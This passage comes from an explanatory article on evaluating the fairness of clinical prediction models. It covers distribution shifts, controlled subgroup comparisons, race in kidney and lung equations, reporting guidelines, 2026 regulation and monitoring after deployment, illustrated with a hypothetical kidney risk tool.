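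- **Outcome shift.** The groups look the same on paper but have different risks: P(X | A) = P(X), while P(Y | X, A) differs. Two groups might have the same ages and blood pressures, but many people in one of them do heavy farm work in extreme heat, which can damage the kidneys and which the records don't mention.
- **Label shift.** The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both: P(Y | A) differs, while P(X | Y, A) = P(X | Y). An infection might be spreading faster in one town than in another and cause the same symptoms in each.
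- **Presentation shift.** The disease is equally common in both groups but looks different: P(Y | A) = P(Y), while P(X | Y, A) differs. A skin infection might affect two groups equally often, but redness is harder to see on darker skin.

The first two fit cases where the recorded characteristics cause the outcome, as smoking causes lung cancer. The other two fit cases where the disease causes what the doctor records, as an infection causes a fever. Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once.

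Pfohl and colleagues then ask which of two fairness criteria the best possible model is certain to meet. Sufficiency is Chouldechova's version of calibration: people with the same score have the same risk, whatever their group. Separation means that people with the disease have the same spread of scores in every group, and so do people without it. A model that meets separation also has equal sensitivity and specificity across groups at any threshold. The answers depend on whether the model uses group membership as an input:

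| Setting | Sufficiency, group not used | Sufficiency, group used | Separation, group not used | Separation, group used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |

"No" means that the criterion isn't guaranteed, though it could still hold by coincidence. A model that uses group membership and fits the data perfectly always meets sufficiency. Separation is guaranteed in only one of the eight cases, so an evaluator who treats unequal error rates as proof of a bad model will often be wrong.

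The label shift row shows why the two criteria conflict. Suppose 10% of patients in one town and 30% in another have an infection. In both towns, 80% of infected people and 10% of the others have a cough. A patient with a cough then has a 47% chance of being infected in the first town and 77% in the second. If the towns are the same size, a model that doesn't use town as an input estimates a 67% chance for everyone with a cough.

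If doctors treat patients whose estimated risk is 50% or more, this model finds 80% of infections in both towns, but its estimates are too high in the first town and too low in the second. A model that includes town as an input gives the correct risks, but it flags nobody in the first town, so its sensitivity is zero there and 80% in the second.

### Comparing similar patients

To find out how much of a gap comes from differences of this kind, Pfohl and colleagues propose what they call controlled evaluation. It compares a group's result with the result for the whole population after weighting that population to resemble the group:

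1. Choose what to match on. It can be the patients' characteristics, the outcome or the model's risk score.
2. For every person in the test data, estimate the probability that someone with that value belongs to the group.
3. Use these probabilities as weights and calculate the metric for the whole population.
4. Calculate the same metric for the group alone, without weights.
5. Subtract the weighted figure from the group's figure. A difference near zero means that the factor chosen in step 1 can explain the gap.

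In the diabetes example, sensitivity is 80% for the two groups together (240 of 300 cases) and 60% for group A. Group A contains 800 of the 1,200 people without diabetes and 200 of the 800 people with it, so the weights are two-thirds and one-quarter. The 60 missed cases are all in people without diabetes, and the 240 found cases are all in people with it. After weighting, there are 60 × 2/3 = 40 missed cases and 240 × 1/4 = 60 found cases, which gives a sensitivity of 60%. This matches group A's sensitivity, so group A's lower rate of diabetes explains the whole shortfall.

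Now suppose that the tool finds only 45 of group A's 60 cases with diabetes, because some records don't mention it, and that the evaluator knows from the test visit who has diabetes. Group A's sensitivity is now 45% and the overall figure is 75%. After weighting, the population's figure is 56%. The mix of patients accounts for about 19 points of the 30-point shortfall, which leaves 11 points unexplained.

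Even the 11-point difference is an underestimate, because group A's own patients count towards the weighted figure. If the evaluator weighted only group B to match group A, the difference would be 15 points. The paper mentions such direct comparisons but warns that they can give a few people extreme weights, whereas no weight can exceed 1 with its own method.

The choice in step 1 determines what the comparison tests. Matching on the characteristics the model uses tests whether group membership predicts risk beyond those characteristics. Matching on the score tests sufficiency. Matching on the outcome suits label shift and is useful for measures that depend on prevalence, such as positive predictive value. It can't change sensitivity, which is calculated only among people with the disease.

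Pfohl and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data, with 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. The results generally matched the theory. Models that used group membership predicted better overall in five of the seven settings. The exceptions were covariate shift and a setting in which the characteristics alone almost revealed each person's group. Models that used group membership were also well calibrated in every setting.

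Net benefit improved, but sensitivity and specificity did not both improve, because a rise in one often came with a fall in the other. Each simulation had two groups and one patient characteristic, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not show how common each kind of shift is among real patients.

The paper's real data come from a census survey of Californians, not from clinical records. The models predicted whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year and whether someone on a low income had public health insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved prediction in nearly every group, and people's other characteristics generally didn't explain the gaps. For income, adding race and ethnicity helped less, and the other characteristics explained more of the gaps. A hospital therefore can't assume that gaps in two models have the same explanation, even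 if both models use the same population.

### When the comparison misleads

An evaluator can mistake a badly fitted model for a difference in case mix. Suppose most people over 85 belong to group A, and the training data included too few people over 85. The tool performs badly for them in both groups. Once the evaluator matches on age, the gap disappears and looks like a difference in case mix, but the developer could have narrowed it by collecting more data on people over 85.

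Matching on the score has a similar weakness. If a tool gave everyone in a group the group's average risk, its scores would be right on average, but it couldn't distinguish sick people from healthy people. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave it to future work to separate errors caused by limited data from those that even the best model would make.

Selection bias is harder to deal with. If selection into the data depends only on the group or on characteristics that the model uses, the best model for each group still gives correct risks in the target population. If selection depends on the outcome alone, the estimated risks are wrong, but people with the same score still have the same risk in every group. If it depends on both the outcome and the group, the estimated risks are wrong and people with the same score can have different risks in different groups.

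For example, suppose that 10% of people with a certain kind of record have kidney disease in both groups. In group B, people with the disease are half as likely as those without it to come in for tests, perhaps because they feel too ill. The rate among group B's participants is then 5.3%. A model that estimates 5.3% would look perfectly calibrated in the data, but many people in group B who should be invited would fall below the threshold. The evaluator can't detect this error from the data alone, and has to know or assume something about who stayed away.

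A gap that case mix explains can still be unjust. The paper points out that unequal social conditions help create health differences between racial and ethnic groups. If group B has more diabetes because its neighbourhoods are poorer, the matching shows that the tool didn't create the gap, but not whether the health service should do something about the diabetes.

### Whether the model should know the group

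The simulations suggest that developers should usually include group membership among a model's inputs. But a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race, according to KFF's brief *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026).

The kidney equation is the best-documented case. The 2021 version dropped race, but *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted it unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and leading pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide switch to race-free estimates in decisions about medicines.

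The old equation affected transplants because patients who aren't yet on dialysis need an estimate below 20 to gain priority on the waiting list, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. If the correction raised a Black patient's estimate by 16%, from 18 to about 21, the patient had to wait until their kidneys were worse.

The American transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function in July 2022. The Markup reports that in January 2023 the network required every transplant programme to review its list and adjust the waiting times of the Black patients affected. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated With Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients* describes a study which found that more than 21,000 candidates gained an average of 1.7 years of waiting time, and that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000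 listings among Black candidates.

A commentator quoted in ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* noted that the gain did not reduce transplants for other patients, but getting onto the list remains the challenge. The study compared rates before and after the change, so other developments may have contributed to the gain. Much of the benefit probably came from restoring patients' lost waiting time, which a new equation alone could not have done.

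A Stanford study, *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, examined whether the new equation changed how often patients were referred to and seen by kidney specialists. Stanford Health Policy's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* calls it the first study to assess the equation's effect on care decisions for patients with chronic kidney disease.

Lung tests have changed in a similar way. Older equations set a lower normal range for Black patients, so a low result could count as normal. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* warns that this could limit access to treatment and disability benefits. According to the trade magazine For The Record, race-neutral equations may increase diagnoses of one type of impairment by 141% among Black people and reduce them among White people. The same test result can therefore be classed as normal at one hospital and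 abnormal at another that uses newer software.

These cases conflict with the simulations less than they seem to. In the simulations, the recorded outcome is correct and group membership helps predict it. The kidney and lung equations included race, which changed the measurements doctors used to decide who was ill. A model trained on those measurements would learn the same error, and adding race as an input would help the model reproduce it more exactly.

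When the outcome is reliable, leaving race or ethnicity out of a model can make its estimates worse for some groups, as it did for Asian participants in the diabetes model from Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues. Au and colleagues found that the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular risk, which don't use race, overestimated risk for Korean adults and underestimated it for Pacific Islanders, although Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion article, calls them highly accurate and notes that they draw on data from 6 million patients.

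A better estimate helps a patient only if it leads to a better decision. *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (Gotkine, 2024) reports on a study of cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in which using race in risk predictions had a smaller clinical benefit than expected.

The kidney tool's 10% threshold may explain this. Suppose that adding ethnicity correctly raises some people's estimated risk from 9% to 11%, so the service now invites them for testing. For every 100 people invited, it finds 11 cases and tests 89 healthy people. At that threshold, the harm of nine needless tests equals the benefit of finding one case, so the net gain is worth about one case. If the correct risk were 30%, the net gain would be worth about 22 cases. An evaluator should therefore look at how many decisions change and how far those patients' true risks are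 from the threshold.

CMSS (2023), the umbrella body for American medical specialty societies, concluded that including race in an algorithm can be beneficial, neutral or harmful, and that the best course will probably differ for each algorithm. It lists replacing race with measures of people's social circumstances as one option. This is often the best thing to try first. If farm work in extreme heat explains why one group has more kidney disease, asking about people's jobs would identify those at risk in every group without raising the risk estimates for office workers in the first group.

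Removing the race label doesn't ensure that a model ignores race. Pfohl and colleagues found that models with and without the label behave much the same when other characteristics almost reveal the group. They cite research in which AI recognised patients' race in medical images, so this could apply to a model that reads scans.

For the kidney tool, the developer could build one version with ethnicity and one without, then compare their calibration and net benefit in every group. The version with ethnicity would need to perform clearly better on new patients to justify its use, because it requires reliable ethnicity labels and, as Riley and colleagues found with their kidney injury model, more data.

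### Finding the cause

The kidney tool's sensitivity was 65% for women and 77.5% for men. A gap like this can have several causes, and each needs a different response. The order of the checks matters because matching patients can hide poor fit, and it gives wrong results if the measurements are wrong.

1. **Chance.** The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 18 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the interval had included zero, the service should have collected more cases before asking the developer to change anything.

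2. **Poor fit from few examples.** The developer can retrain the tool with a quarter, half and all of the women in the training data. If its results for women are still improving at the end, more data should help. The developer can also try a separate model for the group. In the census data, this corrected the income estimates for a small "other" category, whereas adding race and ethnicity to a shared model did not. The response is to recruit more of the group, or to use a model that borrows information from other groups.

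3. **Measurement.** The evaluator checks the outcome first and then the inputs. If the test visit measured only creatinine, it may have missed disease in women with little muscle, and the true gap could be larger than 12.5 points. The response is to measure again with a better test, such as cystatin C, and retrain the tool if its training data contain the same error.

4. **Different case mix.** The evaluator weights all the adults to match the women's ages and illnesses. Suppose this lowers overall sensitivity from 70% to 68%. Case mix then explains two points of the women's five-point shortfall from the overall figure. Forcing equal sensitivity would mean more needless tests for women or more missed cases among men. It is better to look for information that separates the missed women from healthy women with similar records, such as a urine test for protein. If there is none, the service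 could offer kidney tests directly to women whose records reveal little about their risk.

5. **Unequal care.** Three points remain. The evaluator can compare how often doctors tested, diagnosed and referred women and men who had the same kidney function. If doctors followed up fewer of the women's abnormal results, the women's records would contain less for the tool to use. The developer may be able to make the tool cope better with sparse records, but the main response has to come from the practices, which could review every abnormal kidney result that has no diagnosis attached. The two points that case mix explained may need the same response, if more women have advanced illness because doctors treated them later.

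## Reporting the results and deciding on use

After looking for the causes of each gap, the evaluator has to report the results in a form that lets the health service decide which people to use the tool for.

### A results table for the kidney tool

Suppose the service got its 10,000 test results by inviting 12,500 people, chosen at random from the target population. For some of the groups, the sensitivity results might look like this:

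| Group | Share of target population | Share of sample | Cases | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Missing outcomes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 50% | 400 | 77.5% | 73% to 81% | 20% | Adequate |
| Women | 50% | 50% | 600 | 65% | 61% to 69% | 20% | Inadequate |
| People with serious mobility problems | 4% | 3% | 45 | 51% | 37% to 65% | 40% | Inadequate |
| People who need an interpreter | 6% | 4% | 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% | 47% | Unknown |
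| One language community among them | 0.8% | 0.5% | 6 | 67% | 30% to 90% | 52% | Unknown |
| Homeless people | About 0.3% | Not recorded | Not known | None | None | Not known | Unknown |

The groups overlap, so the shares don't add up to 100%. Comparing the two share columns shows who is underrepresented. People who need an interpreter make up 6% of the target population but only 4% of the sample. The service asked people about language and mobility only at the test visit, so the target population shares for these groups have to come from a survey.

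The "cases" column counts only people with kidney disease, so it includes 50 of the 400 people in the sample who need an interpreter. The sensitivity column gives raw results. Any pooled estimates belong in a separate column that states which groups' data they use.

"Missing outcomes" is the share of invited people with no test result. About 750 people who need an interpreter were invited (6% of 12,500) and 400 came, so 47% are missing. The confidence interval doesn't account for these missing results. If the 350 who didn't come have the disease at the same rate as the 400 who did, they include about 44 more cases. The AI's sensitivity for the whole group could then be anywhere from 32% (30 of 94), if it would miss all 44, to 79% (74 of 94), if it would detect them all.

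The same calculation can show that the missing people are unlikely to change a verdict. The missing men probably include about 100 cases, and the tool's sensitivity for men would fall below the 70% minimum only if it flagged fewer than 40 of them. Its sensitivity for women would reach the minimum only if it flagged at least 135 of about 150 missing cases.

The service set the rule for the verdict before seeing the results. "Adequate" means that the whole interval is above 70% and that the tool has a higher net benefit than inviting everybody or nobody. "Inadequate" means that the whole interval is below 70%. Everything else is "unknown", including groups with no estimate. The table still includes homeless people because readers could otherwise assume that the overall result applies to them.

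A full report would have a similar table for specificity, with the number of people without the disease, and a calibration plot for each group. It should also identify who carried out the test. The model card format from Lohachab and colleagues has separate fields for performance claimed by the developer and performance confirmed by an evaluation. In their example card, the developer claims an AUROC of 0.78 and the field for confirmed results is marked "pending".

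### When the result is unknown

When a group's result is unknown, the service can withhold the tool from that group, use it with extra checks, or delay it for everyone until better data exist. The best choice depends partly on what the tool changes. The kidney tool adds invitations on top of the care people already get. If it misses someone, that person is usually no worse off than before, unless a doctor takes the absence of a flag as a sign of healthy kidneys. LabAlert, one of the Stanford tools, lets doctors skip a laboratory test, so an error can take away care the patient would otherwise have received.

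Withholding a tool from an untested group is easiest to defend for a tool like LabAlert. If the tool were used, members of that group would bear a risk that nobody has measured, often without knowing it, while other patients get a tool that has passed its test. A bad experience could also further reduce a community's already low trust in the health service. If the developer can't sell the tool for use in a group without evidence, it has a reason to collect that evidence.

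But withholding the tool can deprive people of a benefit. Suppose the target population is 300,000 adults, of whom 18,000 need an interpreter, and 2,250 of those have kidney disease. Even if sensitivity is 46%, the bottom of the interval, the tool would find 1,035 cases. If specificity is 80%, it would also lead to 3,150 needless tests. At the 10% threshold, these offset the benefit of finding 350 cases. The net gain is equivalent to finding 685 cases with no needless tests, compared with zero for withholding the tool and 500 for inviting everyone in the group. So the service doesn't know whether the tool meets its minimum for this group, but it has fairly good evidence that using the tool is better than withholding it.

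Withholding the tool from a group also requires a reliable way to identify who is in it. The service can't withhold the tool from homeless people if its records don't show who is homeless. Withholding it by ethnicity or language may also break discrimination law.

Using the tool with extra checks lets the group benefit while the service collects the missing evidence. For people who need an interpreter, staff could phone them in their own language instead of sending a letter, and test a random sample of those the tool doesn't flag. If sensitivity were as low as 32%, the tool's net gain would fall to 370 cases, and inviting everyone in the group would be better. The service should therefore decide in advance what result would make it switch to inviting everyone.

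A busy clinic may drop the checks but keep using the tool, leaving the group with an untested tool and no safeguard. The plan should name the person responsible for the checks, give them a budget and set a date on which use in the group ends unless the service renews it.

There are good arguments for delaying the tool for everyone, even though this looks like levelling down. Once the tool is in use, few people may want to pay for a study of a small group. Launching the tool without that group can also leave its members worse off if treatment is scarce. For example, if the tool sends thousands of other patients to kidney specialists, people in the untested group may wait longer for the same appointments. Delay makes most sense when such harm is likely, when the untested group is large, or when a short study would settle the question.

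Using the kidney tool with extra checks is better than delaying it. About 30,000 people in the target population have the disease, and the tool would find about 21,000 of them. Waiting a year for data on people who need an interpreter would postpone all those diagnoses, including most of those in the group that the delay is meant to protect. For a tool that replaces existing care, withholding it from the untested group would usually be safer.

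Members of the public may distinguish getting less benefit from getting worse care. The press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that one principle from workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York was that AI should not result in worse care for any group. Withholding the kidney tool would respect that principle in a narrow sense, because the group's care would stay the same, but it would widen the gap between that group and everyone else.

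An inadequate result doesn't automatically rule out the tool either. Women are better off with the kidney tool than with either simple policy, so the service could use it while the developer improves it. For people with serious mobility problems, the tool's net benefit would be about 0.058 if its specificity is 80%, compared with 0.056 for inviting everyone. The tool adds almost nothing for them, so offering everyone in the group a test at home would be simpler and miss fewer cases.

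### What the reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for prediction models, has 27 items, several of which concern fairness. Researchers should describe known health inequalities between groups, whether they measured the outcome the same way in each group, and anything they did to make the model fairer. They should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and discuss fairness when they interpret the results.

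The STANDING Together recommendations go into more detail. Alderman and colleagues list 11 items for people who use datasets to build or test health AI:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| 2.1a | Full documentation for every dataset, or the reason it is unavailable |
| 2.2a | Groups at risk of worse performance or harm, identified in advance |
| 2.2b | Whether the data represent the intended population, who is underrepresented, and what will be done about it |
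| 2.2c | Any use of attributes such as ethnicity as an input, a proxy or a label |
| 2.2d | Performance in each group compared with the overall result and with other groups, with its uncertainty; an explanation for any group with no data |
| 2.2e | Results of a search for gaps in other groups |
| 2.2f | Any method used to change performance across groups, including different thresholds |
| 2.3a | Limitations of the data, and whether they differ between groups, including people recorded as "unknown" or "other" |
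| 2.3b | Differences between the purpose of the dataset and the purpose of the tool |
| 2.3c | Relevant findings from earlier assessments of the tool or data |
| 2.4a | Clinical risks from uncertain or uneven performance, and a plan to monitor, manage and reduce them |

The results table for the kidney tool covers items 2.2b and 2.2d and part of 2.3a, and the rest must be reported in text. For example, if the service lowered the threshold to 5% for people who need an interpreter, the report would have to give the reason and the results under item 2.2f. Alderman and colleagues neither endorse nor recommend such methods, because researchers are still studying whether they are valid.

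Of the items in the two guidelines, item 2.4a comes closest to addressing the decision about untested groups. It requires a plan but lets the people responsible choose whether to withhold, use or delay the tool. Both guidelines cover what to report and set no standard for how well a tool must work, so a paper could follow every item and still describe a tool that fails half its patients.

Few published studies report this much. In the reviews cited earlier, 5% of machine learning studies assessed fairness and 14% of radiology studies reported performance by demographic group. These percentages describe common practice and do not measure compliance with either guideline.

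Rountree and colleagues found no fairness metrics in 45 prominent papers. They ran their search in November 2023, before TRIPOD+AI came out. It was somewhat common for the papers to compare a measure such as AUROC between groups, but they rarely discussed what a difference meant for fairness. Rountree and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the absence of fairness metrics: a lack of diverse data and uncertainty about how best to use the metrics. Of the 14 cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, 13 had study populations in which one group was the majority. A better reporting guideline can't by itself make study data more diverse.

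### The rules in December 2026

Some of these expectations also appear in law or official guidance, though the details differ between countries and several are changing.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers test a device on data that represent the intended patients and report its performance in subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity. Lohachab and colleagues still described it as a draft in August 2026. FDA guidance isn't binding even when final, so a manufacturer can propose another way to show that a device is safe and effective.

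A separate 2024 rule applies to hospitals and other organisations that use "patient care decision support tools". It applies Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, to these tools. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the term covers paper tools such as triage flowcharts as well as software. Organisations must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use a protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. These duties would cover a kidney tool that uses age and sex.

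That part of the 2024 rule remains in force, although a federal court narrowed other parts in October 2025. The court struck down provisions to the extent that they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions. Section 92.210, on decision tools, is not among them, and according to the notice, the other provisions still apply.

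The second change could matter more for fairness evaluations. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has removed "disparate impact" from its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, these regulations used to prohibit conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as a discriminatory purpose. A gap in a model's performance is nearly always an unintended effect. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so it may now be harder to argue that such a gap breaks the decision-tool rule.

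The US transparency rule is less secure. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to give customers a standard set of facts about the predictive tools they supply, including how they tested validity and fairness. In December 2025, HHS proposed removing that requirement. *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, lists rules from the office responsible among those planned for 2026, though the timetable may change. A hospital should check the rule's current text before relying on it.

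A hospital can also put the same demands in its contracts, which would still apply if the rule disappeared. Runquist provides sample contract clauses and a checklist to use before buying a tool, as part of a discussion of how hospitals can govern AI as federal requirements narrow.

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include medical AI when an outside body must assess the device before sale. Developers must train and test these systems on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people they are intended for, and must look for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

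As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, to August 2028. Either way, the duties don't yet bind device manufacturers in December 2026, but the EU's medical device regulation already requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale.

The UK still regulates medical AI under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the government is reforming. In September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA published 44 recommendations. The press release describes staged authorisations, which would allow a new model to be used under close supervision before it received fuller approval. This would be a national version of using a tool with extra checks. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, public access to safety information about each device, and stronger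 enforcement powers for the MHRA.

The full report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), asks readers to consider how every recommendation affects everyone, not only the majority. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Manufacturers' legal duties won't change until the government amends the regulations.

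None of these American, European or British rules sets a minimum sensitivity for each group. A health service that wants one has to set its own, as the kidney service did.

### Monitoring after deployment

A results table describes the tool and its patients at one point in time. Alderman and colleagues warn that the groups at risk of harm can change over time, and so can a tool's performance, so evaluators need to repeat their tests. The causes can be gradual, such as an ageing population, or sudden, such as a new blood test or a vaccination campaign.

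A group's results can worsen even if the tool works as well as before for each kind of patient. Suppose that, among patients who need an interpreter, the kidney tool finds 65% of cases in settled residents and 40% in recent arrivals, whose records are short. If recent arrivals account for 20% of the group's cases, the tool's sensitivity for the group is 60%. If their share rises to 60%, sensitivity falls to 50%. The group has only 5% of all cases, so overall sensitivity would drop by about half a percentage point, and nobody would notice the group's decline without separate results.

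Sensitivity is harder to measure once the tool is in use, because the service mainly tests people the tool has flagged. Those tests reveal the cases the tool finds but not those it misses, so the service needs to keep testing a random sample of people the tool has not flagged.

In the original test, 210 of the 3,730 unflagged women had kidney disease, or 5.6%. Suppose that a year later the tool flags the same share of women and finds cases at the same rate, but tests on 1,000 unflagged women find 80 cases, or 8%. The tool would then miss about 298 cases for every 390 it found, and its sensitivity for women would be 57% instead of 65%. Allowing for chance in the sample of unflagged women, sensitivity would be between about 51% and 62%, so the decline is probably real.

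This approach works for women, but not for a language community with a handful of cases a year. For a group this small, the service can watch for other signs of problems, such as members who receive no score, unanswered invitations and appointments without an interpreter. It can also combine cases from several years, provided it records which version of the tool assessed each one.

The evaluator should set limits for each measure in advance. For example, the service might investigate if a group's attendance falls by ten percentage points, and stop relying on the tool alone for any group where the whole interval for its sensitivity is below 50%. Checking many groups every month will produce false alarms, so the service should investigate a first warning before changing the tool.

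It is uncertain whether health services can do all this. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a British charity that supplied research to the UK commission, said in its press release that the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. The MHRA has begun to work on the problem through its AI Airlock, a programme for testing how to regulate medical AI. Applications opened in October for a phase on monitoring devices in use, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

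The target population statement also needs review. The kidney service promised to review its statement every year, but it should do so sooner if there is a new version of the tool, a new kidney test, a merger with a neighbouring service or a large change in who registers with its practices. The service should then compare each group's current share of the target population with its share in the results table. If the share of people who need an interpreter has risen from 6% to 10%, the old result covers less of the current population, and the service should retest the tool on that group first.
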